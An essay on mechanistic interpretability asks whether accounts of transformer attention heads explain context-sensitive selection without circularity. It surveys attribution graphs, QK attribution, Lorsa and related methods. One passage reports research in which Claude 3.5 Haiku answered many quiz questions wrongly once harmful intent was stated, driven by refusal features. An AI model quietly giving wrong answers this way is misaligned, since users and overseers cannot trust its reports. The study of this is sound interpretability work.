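A description without homunculi is still of little use if it describes the wrong parts. In 2007 Craver proposed mutual manipulability as a test of which parts belong to a mechanism. A part belongs if changing its activity changes the behaviour of the whole, and changing the behaviour of the whole changes the part's activity. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) quotes Craver as adding that a part is irrelevant if neither manipulation has any effect.

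In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter raised a difficulty that led Craver to revise the test. To show that one thing affects another, an experimenter should change the first without directly changing the second. But the behaviour of a whole consists in what its parts do, so nobody can change that behaviour without directly changing some of the parts.

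Craver and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as a process that leads from an input to an output, and ask which parts lie on the way. They regard the following results as jointly sufficient to show that a part belongs:

- The output changes or fails to appear when experimenters supply the input but block the part.
- The output appears when they stimulate the part.
- The part is active when they supply the input and the output follows normally.
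- The activity they block or stimulate is of the same kind as the part's normal activity and in an overlapping range.

Applying this test to language models is an inference from the philosophical literature. In the multiple-choice example, the input is the question and the output is the letter. Researchers could ablate a head and see whether the model still answered B. They could also copy the head's activity from a run with the World War II question into a run with the Civil War question, and see whether the answer changed from C to B. The requirement about normal activity helps in assessing steering experiments. If researchers turn a feature up to many times its highest value on real text, they may force an answer without showing that the feature usually contributes to it.

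A part can fail the test and still belong to the mechanism. Each of a person's two kidneys can regulate the concentration of the blood, so removing one may have no effect. The same could happen with two attention heads that do the same job. Craver and colleagues accept this, because they offer only a sufficient condition. Baumgartner and Casini object that the revised test therefore cannot show which parts do *not* belong. They also object that it detects only ordinary causes between the input and the output, and no longer a special relation between a whole and its parts. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* reaches a similar conclusion. This second objection matters less for neural networks, because most researchers want to find those intermediate causes.

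More importantly, Baumgartner and Casini point out that tapping a worm on the head changes the input, but changing how the worm responds to taps would require rewiring its brain. Context-sensitive behaviour, like the worm's way of responding, is a relation between many inputs and their outputs. An experiment on a single question can identify the parts that help to produce the answer "B", but those parts may not be the ones that make the answer depend on the question.

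The test also does not detect homunculi, because a head that makes the difference between B and C will pass whether researchers describe it by its matrices or as "the head that knows what matters".

### Mechanistic explanation of neural networks

Philosophers of interpretability have adopted much of this framework. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, recommend that researchers study complex networks as biologists study organisms. Researchers should identify the parts and their roles, then try to rebuild the system from what they have learned, a step called recomposition. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, cites a study of a circuit that detects curves in an image classifier. The researchers set out to describe the circuit's algorithm in understandable terms and then implement it from scratch in a new network. Such a reconstruction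 is a demanding check for homunculi, because nobody can program a component specified only as doing the right thing.

Kästner and Crook use CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to show what knowledge of a network's organisation can add to an explanation. When researchers stuck a label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A tool that highlights the influential parts of an image would highlight the label, but would not explain why CLIP relied on it instead of the fruit. Researchers then found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. The case also shows that a mechanistic explanation can account for a failure of context-sensitivity, because a written word and the object it names activated some of the same components even when the word had no bearing on what the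 labelled object was.

Mechanistic explanations have to stop somewhere. According to Rabiza, they usually stop at components that a field regards as unproblematic, and which components those are depends on practical considerations and on what people want to know. Williams and colleagues similarly note that one neuroscientist may treat the firing of a neuron as a simple activity, while another explains it by the opening and closing of ion channels; neither level is more real than the other.

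Stopping at components that a field regards as unproblematic is sensible for most purposes, but it is too lenient for the present question. Researchers could become so used to attention patterns that they no longer saw them as needing explanation, and their explanations would then stop at the selection they were meant to explain. To discharge a homunculus, researchers must reach operations that lack the ability being explained, however familiar the intermediate components have become.

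### Long and short descriptions

The simplest way to avoid circularity would be to describe everything about a network, but a complete description can still leave its behaviour unexplained. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note that researchers already know a network's weights and architecture, can calculate its output for any input, and can measure and alter its internal activity as precisely as they like. Even so, they often cannot explain how the network performs a task.

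A list of every arithmetic step in a network can avoid circularity without explaining context-sensitivity. In the original translation model, an attention head multiplies a vector of 512 entries by a matrix to get a query of 64 entries, which takes 32,768 multiplications. The key takes the same number and the dot product takes another 64, so a single attention score takes 65,600. A complete list of these multiplications would contain no homunculus, because a clerk with a calculator could carry out every step without knowing what the text was about. But the clerk would not know why the score was higher for "1945" than for "1865". Rabiza makes the same point about neurons, which perform simple arithmetic but in isolation reveal little about how they contribute to the network's behaviour.

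A short description such as "the head attends to the year of the event the question is about" explains more than a full description because it covers many prompts and suggests what would happen if the question changed. But the phrase "the event the question is about" may presuppose the selection of the relevant event, which was supposed to be explained. The full description avoids this circularity but explains little.

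Short explanations are valuable because understanding is closely related to compression. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of an ideal pendulum, where one equation and the starting conditions replace an endless list of positions. They add that not every compression helps understanding, since nobody understands a file better after zipping it.

The dilemma allows for descriptions that are both short and non-circular. Webb's model of the cricket is one, because it explains the cricket's success by a difference between two ears and a rate of decay, without referring to what is relevant. It is uncertain whether a language model has a comparable description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise, and they argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it. If the conjecture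 is false for context-sensitive behaviour, the only non-circular account may be one that nobody can understand.

### Four tests for a non-circular account

The following tests are a synthesis of the ideas above, and not the proposal of any one author:

1. *Plain operations.* Researchers can state each operation without using words such as "relevant", "appropriate" or "correct".
2. *Selection by the network itself.* The network's own operations, as the account describes them, settle which components act on a given text. The analyst does not.
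3. *Success in new contexts.* Researchers fix the account in advance, and it correctly predicts behaviour in contexts they did not use to develop it.
4. *A description simpler than the network.* The account is substantially simpler than a full list of weights and calculations.

If the demand for plain operations concerns only words, a researcher can meet it by replacing "relevant" with "salient" or "high-priority" without changing the explanation. A better test is whether someone could carry out the operation without knowing the right answer, or even the language of the prompt, as the novice cook can follow the recipe. Figdor would object that a part may have the same capacity as the whole. But the test allows researchers to use "relevant" as shorthand at one level if they can replace it with plain operations at a lower one.

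The demand that the network itself make the selection is compatible with many philosophers' view that a component's function depends on the analysis being given. For Cummins, the heart's function is to pump only relative to an analysis of how the body transports food and oxygen. In an analysis of some other capacity, its noise might matter instead. Kästner and Crook hold that the relevance of a system's elements depends on what a person wants to know, and Williams and colleagues say much the same about levels of description. These views concern which components researchers choose to describe. That choice doesn't determine which of those components act on a particular text, just as a physiologist's interest in pumping has no effect on when the heart beats.

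The two kinds of choice are hard to separate in practice, because a researcher who sees the prompt before deciding which components to merge or leave out may do some of the selecting. Nizami's *Reductionism ad absurdum* makes a similar charge against neuroscience, where scientists who interpret the signals of neurons stand in for a homunculus that reads them. Nizami denies that Dennett's strategy removes the homunculus.

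Prediction in new contexts is a familiar scientific test of an explanation, but an imperfect one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make falsifiability part of their definition of mechanistic interpretability. However, an account of a network might be correct and still too difficult to apply to a new prompt, just as a physicist can explain why a falling leaf swirls without being able to predict its path. A poor explanation can also predict accurately. For example, "The model picks the option that answers the question" is circular, but it will predict a capable model's answers very well.

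A better test therefore covers predictions about the network's internal activity as well as its answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation leads to the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's intermediate steps also closely match the model's activity at each layer. A restatement of the behaviour may predict the network's answers, but it is much less likely to predict which attention heads will respond to an unfamiliar question.

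The demand for simplicity is the least certain of the four. Different formal measures of simplicity can rank the same descriptions differently, and a network may have no simple description, in which case a complicated account would not be the researchers' fault. Cummins also expects a good analysis of a sophisticated capacity to involve complex organisation, so an account that is much too simple has probably left part of the capacity to an unexplained homunculus.

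Each test rules out explanations that the others would allow. The full list of weights passes the first three tests but fails on simplicity, while "The model picks the option that answers the question" is simple and predicts well but contains no plain operations. An attribution graph with recorded attention weights is simpler than the network, and its multiplications and additions are plain enough even where the labels on its features are not. But it fails the requirement that the network itself make the selection, because the researchers copied the attention weights from a completed run. If the question changes, they have to run the model again to find out where its heads attend.

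## Why an attention head attends where it does

Researchers copy attention weights from a completed run because this reduces most of a network's calculation to addition. Doing so makes attribution graphs practical, but it leaves out the calculation of where each head attends, which is the step that matters most for context-sensitive behaviour.

### How freezing makes a graph linear

To build a graph for one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues run the model and record its internal activity. They replace the MLP layers with transcoder features and add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, so that the rebuilt model gives exactly the original output on this prompt. They then freeze the attention patterns at their recorded values, along with the factors by which the model rescales its vectors between layers. After this, the total input to any feature $t$ is a plain sum over the earlier nodes $s$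 of the graph:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of the earlier node, and $w_{s \to t}$ sums the contributions of every route from $s$ to $t$, whether the route stays at one position or passes through the OV circuits of attention heads. Suppose a feature for the name "Sally" has an activity of 5, and two heads carry it to the last position with attention weights of 0.8 and 0.5. If the first head's OV circuit passes on the full amount and the second passes on 0.4 of it, the connection's strength is 5 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 5.

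This sum treats the 0.8 and 0.5 as fixed numbers. When the model runs, they depend on the vectors at all the positions the head can read, so a feature can affect both what the heads copy and where they attend. The effect of one feature on the output would then depend on which others were present, and we could no longer add the features' separate contributions to get the total.

A rebuilt model can match the original exactly on one prompt and still work differently. Ameisen and colleagues therefore ablated features in the original model and compared the effects on later features with the influence they had calculated from the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good evidence that the graphs track real causes, at least among those they include.

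The limitation appears with a very simple prompt, "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph has strong connections from "Sally" features on the earlier word to the output "Sally". This explanation amounts to saying that the model answered "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues concede that one might even see this as a step backwards, since earlier methods had explained the same behaviour in small models.

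Ameisen and colleagues report "many cases" in which frozen attention makes their graphs "essentially useless", and suspect that attention is central to the model's behaviour on a wide variety of prompts. Their published case studies can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, because they concentrated on examples where it did little harm. Even in one of these, the graph for the fictional National Digital Analytics Group, the word "National" has almost no influence on the completion "DAG". They think the word mainly affects where the heads attend, which the graph omits.

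### Two questions and one set of weights

A small invented example shows what a frozen attention pattern leaves out. A text mentions "1945" and "Berlin", and a head at the end of a question starting with "when" or "where" attends only to these two words. The head's QK circuit gives a score of 4 to "when" with a date and to "where" with a place, and 0 to the other two pairings. Since $e^4$ is about 54.6 and $e^0$ is 1, the word with the higher score receives a weight of 54.6/55.6, or about 0.982.

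| Question | "1945" (date) | "Berlin" (place) |
|---|---|---|
| "when" | score 4, weight 0.982 | score 0, weight 0.018 |
| "where" | score 0, weight 0.018 | score 4, weight 0.982 |

The four scores in the table stay the same when the question changes, but the question word determines which row applies, so the head's attention depends on context even though its weights are fixed. If researchers record the attention pattern on the "when" question and reuse it for "where", the head still puts 0.982 of its attention on "1945" and copies a date when the question asks for a place. They could record a second pattern, but they would need another for every new kind of question, whereas the table also covers texts with other dates and places.

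This calculation does not require a judgment of relevance. The question word is one of the two inputs to the score, and it alone determines which row the head uses. This avoids the regress that worried Dreyfus, which would begin if the head needed another mechanism to select the row.

But the toy head cannot distinguish between the three options in the question about World War II. All three are dates, so "when" would give each of them a score of 4 and a weight of one third. To prefer "1945", a head needs a key that also carries other information, such as a link to the event. The example also assumes that the date and place features are already active on the right words. Activating the right feature is easy for "1945" and harder for "Washington", which can be a person, a city or a government. An explanation of attention therefore has to cover both the weights of the QK circuit and the features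 that earlier layers supply to it.

### Splitting the score into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues apply the same idea to the heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku and call the method QK attribution. It works because the attention score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in the vector at the reading position when the vector at the source position is held fixed, and vice versa. They train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer. The autoencoder expresses the vector $x_i$ at any position $i$ as a constant $b$, plus a sum of features $f_m(x_i)\, d_m$, plus an error $\varepsilon_i$.

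Substituting this into the score for positions $i$ and $j$, before the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, and multiplying out gives

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{m,n} f_m(x_i)\, f_n(x_j)\, \big(d_m^\top W_{QK}\, d_n\big) + \text{terms containing } b \text{ or } \varepsilon$$

where $W_{QK}$ is short for $W_Q^\top W_K$. Each term in the sum multiplies the activity of one feature at the reading position, the activity of another at the source, and a fixed number that records how strongly this head's weights respond to the pair. In the toy example, the fixed numbers are the 4s and 0s. They are the same for every text, and only the activities change.

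The expansion is exact but long. If 100 features are active at each position, adding the constant and the error gives 102 components on each side, and so 102 × 102 = 10,404 terms for one head and one pair of positions. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and examine the largest.

Researchers also have to find out which heads to examine. A connection in an ordinary attribution graph sums over every route through the attention layers, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers crossed. In a model with 16 heads per layer, information that crosses five layers can pass through one head or none at each layer, so there are 17⁵, or about 1.4 million, possible routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this growth by placing features at every layer, so that each connection spans only one. They can then calculate how much each head contributes to a connection, which they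 call the head loading. However, they lose the linear treatment of the MLP layers that transcoders made possible, and some of the connections they find may hold only for the prompt being studied.

### How the model gets back to Aunt Sally

Researchers worked out the basic mechanism in small models with two attention layers and no MLPs. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. In "Aunt Sally", the position of "Sally" then records that the previous token was "Aunt". A head in the second layer, called an induction head, forms its query from the current token and its keys from this copied information. When the text reaches "Aunt" again, the query matches the key at "Sally", so the head attends there and copies the name. The same steps would work for an invented word, since they only compare and copy.

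In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Kamath and colleagues found the same two stages with richer features. In the first stage, heads carry information from "Aunt" to "Sally". Their scores come mostly from pairing "first name" features at "Sally" with features at "Aunt" for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". The position of "Sally" then carries a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. In the second stage, the heads that carry "Sally" to the later "Aunt" combine two rules of thumb, one favouring any name and the other favouring names of aunts and uncles.

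To test the second stage, the researchers chose the heads with high loadings, roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads, and reduced the aunt-or-uncle feature on "Sally" inside the QK circuits of those heads only. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The experiment is well aimed because it changed only the basis on which the heads attend to "Sally" and left the information they would copy intact. The account is less tidy because the intervention needed so many heads. When the researchers froze the attention of all the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

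A single head's score can have several independent sources, as an example with a longer name shows. When the text contains "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends in "Aunt Mary", the model continues with "Sue". One group of terms in the score pairs "Mary" features at the reading position with features for the token after "Mary". Another pairs the aunt-or-uncle feature with itself. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with the aunt-or-uncle feature, are weak, so the head adds two separate matches rather than testing for one combined condition. The query-side constant also interacts with general name features, so these heads tend to attend to names regardless of the query's features. Kamath and colleagues call even this picture a dramatic oversimplification.

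If the ability in this example is "attending to what is relevant", these terms come close to explaining it without presupposing it, because a person could compute them from the feature activities without knowing who Aunt Sally is. The features themselves still need explaining, but here they need little explanation, because "Aunt" is a title in nearly every text and the model can classify it as one with little context.

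### The opposite of small

Context matters more in a French prompt. Given *Le contraire de "petit" est "* ("The opposite of 'small' is"), the model answers "grand". The original graph had connections from features for "small" to features for "large". Ameisen and colleagues had suspected that special heads reverse the meaning of what they copy, but they could not confirm this or explain why such heads would reverse the adjective in this prompt but not adjectives elsewhere.

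Kamath and colleagues found that a limited group of heads carries the connection from "small" to "large". Their attention depended partly on features for the idea of an opposite at the reading position (the query side) and features for adjectives at the source (the key side). When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features on the query side, "grand" became much less probable, and the model instead predicted "petit" and French near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing the adjective features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

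Without the "opposite" features, the model answered wrongly, but it still represented smallness at the last position and still answered in French, so the intervention removed little besides the reversal. The heads' dependence on these features also explains why they are less active in ordinary sentences about small things, where no "opposite" feature is active at the reading position.

Yet this account explains less than the one for Aunt Sally. The features for "opposite" appear at the end of the sentence, several words after *contraire*, so earlier heads must have moved the information there, and their attention needs explaining too. An adjective feature also supports every adjective equally. If the sentence had contained a second adjective, as in "According to my old teacher, the opposite of 'small' is", the adjective terms would support "old" as well as "small", and some other term would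 have to distinguish them.

### What a list of feature pairs leaves out

QK attribution explains a score, but the attention weight depends on how that score compares with the others. If a term adds 3 to the score of both words in the toy example, "when" gives 7 to "1945" and 3 to "Berlin", but the weights are still 0.982 and 0.018. Such a term would be near the top of a sorted list without affecting the weights. Conversely, a head may attend to one word mainly because a negative term lowers the score of its closest rival. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the positive and negative terms for every position, but they must search by hand for the inhibitory effects that matter.

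Attention scores can also depend on position in a way that no list of residual-stream features can capture. Many transformers use rotary embeddings, which adjust the query and key calculations according to the two tokens' positions, and this positional information is not in the residual stream. In induction, this matters when a text mentions two aunts. The model should presumably return to the more recent one, but both names carry the aunt-or-uncle feature, so that feature cannot distinguish them. Kamath and colleagues leave the influence of position for later work.

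The error terms are needed because the features capture only part of the network's activity. In the aunt and antonym examples, the researchers found interpretable terms despite the errors. At the other extreme, Ameisen and colleagues describe a request, written in scrambled capitals and lower-case letters, for password-stealing software. Nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so nobody could trace why the model's refusal features became active. A feature dictionary trained on ordinary text is likely to fit worst in unusual contexts, which are where we would most like to see how a model selects what matters.

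Finally, each list is specific to one prompt. The numbers $d_m^\top W_{QK}\, d_n$ are the same for all texts, but researchers choose the heads and terms based on which values were large on that prompt. If the model rescales its vectors before the attention layer, they must also use the scaling recorded on that prompt.

### Replacing the attention layer

Other researchers have looked for better units of analysis than heads. One head may take part in several unrelated operations, and one operation may be spread over several heads, an arrangement known as attention superposition. The QK circuit of a single head can then be misleading, because its attention score mixes the conditions for different operations. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an attempt to interpret every head in GPT-2, which failed for more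 than 90 per cent of them.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe a replacement for attention heads called a multi-token transcoder. Each of its features has its own attention pattern, a weighted combination of the original heads' patterns. They trained versions with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model and found many features with clear patterns, including one that attends to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. Restricting each feature to one head typically required two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, which supports the idea of attention superposition.

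The transcoder cannot explain how the model picks out surprising items, because it takes its attention patterns from the heads it replaces. A feature that attends to those items therefore gives less of an account of relevance than it seems to. Jermyn and colleagues acknowledge this, writing of multiple-choice questions that "all of the interesting logic" lies in choosing which answer to attend to.

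They therefore also tried to rebuild the attention patterns from pairs of learned query and key features, where each query feature interacts only with its own partner. Their early results, which they compare to something a colleague might share at a lab meeting, were mixed. About a thousand features for various forms of induction, including one for repeated surnames, accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more features of the simplest kind did not improve its accuracy. The researchers suspect that a reasonable number of one-dimensional pairs may be unable to reproduce the patterns.

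He et al. met a similar obstacle with a different method, low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa). Lorsa replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads that each copy information along a single direction. In each layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, about 6,000 heads replace the original 12, and only the 64 most active contribute at any position. Unlike the multi-token transcoder, Lorsa computes its own queries and keys, so it can form a new attention pattern for a new text.

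Some of the resulting heads are very specific, such as one that performs induction only for the word "you". In the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the prompt "36+62=" activates three heads that read the first number. One responds if the number lies between 27 and 43, another if its last digit is 4, 5 or 6, and the third if its last digit is 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions, so together these crude conditions select the right number, much as Dennett's procedure for discharging a homunculus requires.

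Only the OV side of these heads is simple. He et al. found that shortening the queries and keys markedly reduced performance, so they kept them at their original length and made groups of 64 or 128 heads share QK weights. They consider this sharing a significant limitation because it is unclear whether heads with a common QK circuit can be understood independently. They also suggest that some conditions for attending may need many dimensions, as induction does when it has to match whichever token came before.

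The two approaches can be combined. OpenMOSS, the team behind Lorsa, has built graphs that use Lorsa heads for attention and transcoders for the MLP layers, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers them for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. For each Lorsa head, users can list the features and pairs of features that contributed most to its attention. These graphs no longer need attention patterns from the original model, but they describe the replacement model, and He and colleagues found that Lorsa's QK circuits do not simply copy the original ones. Even a correct account of how Lorsa selects a word might therefore be wrong about Qwen.

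### Looking for directions in the queries and keys

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, work with the original heads and need no autoencoder. They collect many queries together with two kinds of keys, some that match the query in a chosen respect and some that don't. For each group, they average the matrix formed by multiplying every entry of the query by every entry of the key, and then subtract one average from the other:

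$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[\,q k^\top \mid \text{match}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,q k^\top \mid \text{no match}\,]$$

Whatever the two groups share cancels out, leaving the directions along which queries and keys agree when they match in the chosen respect. In the toy example, if "when" and "where" were equally common, the method would find a single axis with dates at one end and places at the other.

Lee and colleagues studied heads in Llama 3.1-8B that attend to the items in a list that belong to a category named at the end, such as the fruits in a list of fruits, animals and vehicles. Each of five categories occupied one direction. When they swapped the coordinates of, for example, a fruit and an animal along these directions, much of the attention moved from one to the other. Swaps along random directions had far less effect. Some of the attention did not move, so these directions explain only part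 of how the heads select items.

A second experiment used prompts that described objects in labelled boxes, followed by a question such as which box holds the jam. The same heads used two cues at once, the object's identity and its place in the order of mention. Order took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. Changing either cue moved some of the attention to another box, and changing both moved most of it. The researchers tested the order cue with questions about objects that had not been the query object when they built $\Delta C$, so the result for that cue extends beyond the prompts they started from.

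Lee and colleagues split each score into a part due to order, a part due to identity and a remainder that the method doesn't explain. In their worked example, the remainder was visible on many tokens. The main drawback is that researchers must choose which distinction to test in advance, such as "fruit" versus "not fruit". They can therefore confirm that a head uses a distinction, but they cannot discover one that nobody has thought of.

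The matrix $W_{QK}$ offers candidates that do not depend on such a choice. A standard piece of linear algebra, the singular value decomposition, writes any matrix as a sum of matched pairs of directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ with strengths $\sigma_k$, so that

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_k (x_i \cdot u_k)\, \sigma_k\, (v_k \cdot x_j)$$

A head with queries of length 64 has at most 64 pairs of singular directions, compared with the thousands of feature pairs in QK attribution. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) prove that if training rewards a head for attending only when two particular features are present, and the features are evenly spread, the head ends up with a single pair of singular directions that points exactly along those two features. In their small trained models, the alignment also appeared for many pairs at once.

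Franco and colleagues also deal with part of the softmax problem. They decompose the attended token's relative attention, which is its score minus the average score of the other tokens, rather than the score itself. In the toy example this is 4, and adding 3 to both scores leaves it at 4, so a term that raises every score equally drops out. But the average can still hide which of the other tokens mattered. If one of ten other tokens scores high and nine score low, the attended token can have the same relative attention as it would if all ten had middling scores, yet receive a quite different weight.

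In Pythia-160M, Franco and colleagues examined heads that earlier work had linked to a task in which the model completes a sentence with the right one of two names. One to four pairs of directions were typically enough to account for the heads' relative attention. When the researchers rotated the directions at random, so few pairs were no longer enough. This fits the idea that the heads respond to a few features at a time. However, the researchers did not check what the directions represent in real models, so a direction that mathematically explains where a head attends may still have no description that people can understand.

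### Training a model to attend to less

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, change the model to make it easier to explain. They add a gate between every pair of positions, which opens with a probability that depends on the query and the key, and then continue training with a penalty on open gates. The penalty grows while the model predicts text about as well as before and shrinks when its predictions get worse. After this training, GPT-2 used 0.22 per cent of its attention connections and OLMo-7B, a larger open model, used 0.44 per cent, with only slightly higher losses than the originals.

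Explanations of the sparse model are much smaller. In a task where GPT-2 has to copy the next letter of a repeated sequence, 9 heads accounted for 90 per cent of the sparse model's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. Explaining 90 per cent of a connection in an attribution graph took on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions in the sparse model.

A very small model trained to add two-digit numbers shows that sparse attention can still depend on context. Its first layer attends to the digits it has to add, and the next layer attends to the carried digit only if there is one. An ordinary model trained on the same task also gets the sums right, but it spreads its attention so widely that the pattern reveals little.

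Draye and colleagues also examined how their sparse GPT-2 completes "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small". Five pairs of positions accounted for 80 per cent of the connection from "large" to "small", whereas the original model needed more than forty heads. The result only partly agrees with the one for Claude, although they describe the two as agreeing. The features for "opposite" influenced the keys in the sparse GPT-2, whereas Kamath and colleagues found them at work on the query side in Claude. Two models can therefore solve the same problem by combining the same kinds of features in different ways. The same may be true of a model before and after sparse training, so an explanation of the sparse model is only a hypothesis about the original.

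### Does the network make the selection?

Multi-token transcoders and frozen attribution graphs both fail the second of the four tests, selection by the network itself, because they take their attention patterns from the original heads. Lorsa and sparse post-training pass, but Lorsa does so for a replacement and sparse post-training for a retrained model, not the original model.

QK attribution is harder to classify. If researchers keep every term for every position and then apply the softmax, the account reproduces the head's attention on any text, because it is the same calculation written out in full. But with 10,404 terms for each pair of positions, one head reading 50 tokens would need about 520,000. The full account therefore passes the second test but fails the fourth, which requires a description simpler than the network. A list of the five largest terms is simple enough, but those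 five may not produce the observed pattern by themselves.

Researchers could test whether a short list of terms is sufficient to explain where the heads attend. They could fix the list using the question about World War II, calculate the scores for the question about the Civil War from the new feature activities alone, and compare the result with where the heads actually attend. The experiments on Aunt Sally and the French antonym show that the listed features are causes of the selection, but not that the list is sufficient. The involvement of 3 to 10 per cent of heads suggests that a sufficient list would be long.

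How much a successful list would explain depends on which features it contains. For induction in a two-layer model, the chain ends at the identity and order of the tokens, which the network receives as input. For the multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues followed the chain back to features that they label "correct answer". Error terms hid most of what produces those features.

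## Components described as marking relevance or correctness

When Claude 3.5 Haiku processes a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, features labelled "correct answer" become active on "1945", which is option B. Kamath and colleagues found a fairly small group of attention heads that carry information from this option to the final bracket, where the model has to supply a letter. One term in these heads' attention scores pairs the "correct answer" features with the constant part of the query, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any text. They do so more strongly when the bracket carries a feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. Their OV circuits then copy the letter "B" to the bracket. The date does not contain that letter, so the researchers suppose that earlier attention moved it from the option's label to the date.

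To test this mechanism, they turned down the "correct answer" features on the key side for option B, and in two further experiments they also turned them up for option A or option C. The model's answer changed with the steering, and they regard the mechanism as validated. The last two experiments are more informative, because turning the features down on B alone might only have damaged the model's ability to answer. Attention seems to play a similar role in other models. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) traced the choice of answer letter to the attention heads in a few middle layers.

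The steering experiments show that the heads depend on a feature that marks an answer as correct. Pairing two features and copying a letter are simple operations, so this step passes the first of the four tests. But the account still has to explain how the answer came to be marked, because that is the step that requires knowledge of history.

Kamath and colleagues traced the "correct answer" features to two groups of features, one on the date, for "1945" in the context of the end of World War II, and one on the words of the question, for the end of the war. This suggests that the model matches the event in the question with the event associated with the date, which would be another plain operation. But error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens, so the researchers know some of the inputs but not how the model combines them. The features on the date also need explaining, because the United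 Nations was founded in 1945 too, and something must make the model connect the date with the war here.

### Correct, or about to be chosen?

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results, describes an experiment that distinguishes between two possibilities: a "correct answer" feature might mark the correct option, or it might only mark the option the model is about to choose. In the second case, the label would restate the model's output and explain nothing.

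Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 questions in a two-option test correctly. Its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent when the prompt began with a statement that the user intended to use the answer to do harm. The "correct answer" features were then weaker overall, but they were still more active on the correct option in about 93 per cent of cases. But the heads that normally carry the correct answer forward often attended to the wrong option.

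The cause was a second pair of features, a refusal feature at the reading position and features for harmful content at the options. Together they lowered the heads' scores, and this could outweigh the "correct answer" features. When the researchers weakened the refusal feature alone, accuracy rose to 93 per cent. The refusal feature barely interacted with the "correct answer" features.

The "correct answer" features therefore carry information that the model can fail to use, so they don't just restate its choice. The experiment also shows an advantage of describing components in terms of plain operations. A sum of positive and negative terms explains the wrong answers, while the description "this head selects the correct answer" gives no reason to expect them.

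### The same head on ordinary text

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined one of these answer-selection heads on a broad range of text. The examples that activated it most included a dialogue between two speakers and a function that classifies the sentiment of a text, but no multiple-choice questions. The absence of such questions did not surprise the researchers, because they are rare and a model is unlikely to reserve a head for them.

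In every example Luger and colleagues analysed, the OV circuit copied whatever content was stored at the attended position. The QK circuit was harder to describe. On the key side, it responded to features for content that the model had marked as relevant, and on the query side, to features indicating that the model was about to produce content that fits the mark. They conclude that selecting answers is one case of a more general behaviour, in which the head helps the model repeat earlier content by identifying what the model is about to mention.

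The features differ completely from one kind of text to another. For instance, the query feature for multiple-choice answers is never active together with the key feature for sentiment. The head might therefore perform one operation or many unrelated ones that look alike. To find out which, the researchers multiplied the "correct answer" direction by the head's key matrix and looked for other features that ended up close to it. The closest ones represented other kinds of relevant content, although in the residual stream they were nearly at right angles to the "correct answer" feature. The query side showed the same pattern.

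This is possible because a head's keys are much shorter than the vectors in the residual stream, so the key matrix must discard most of the information. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but a matrix that keeps only the first number turns both into 1. Likewise, the head can respond in the same way to marks that the rest of the network represents differently. For comparison, the researchers ran the analysis on a head that links the two parts of a year such as "1776", which the model splits into "1" and "776". The features most strongly connected to a year feature were all about years.

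Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head does a single job, but they are not fully convinced. They analysed only a handful of examples and say they lack a "crisp enough hypothesis" to validate. With a precise description of the head, they could check every example and notice exceptions. Their current description is loose. It has fitted so far, but it is hard to say what would fail to fit, because almost any word that a text later returns to is relevant in some sense.

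### Homunculus or promissory note

If the explanation ends with a head that attends to "content the model has marked as relevant", it contains a homunculus, because nobody could program a component from the instruction to mark what is relevant. The HeadVis result makes this problem worse in one respect, since a mark for relevance in general seems to require the ability that Dreyfus and Wheeler accused cognitive science of leaving unexplained, while a mark found only in quizzes might come from a mechanism as specialised as the cricket's.

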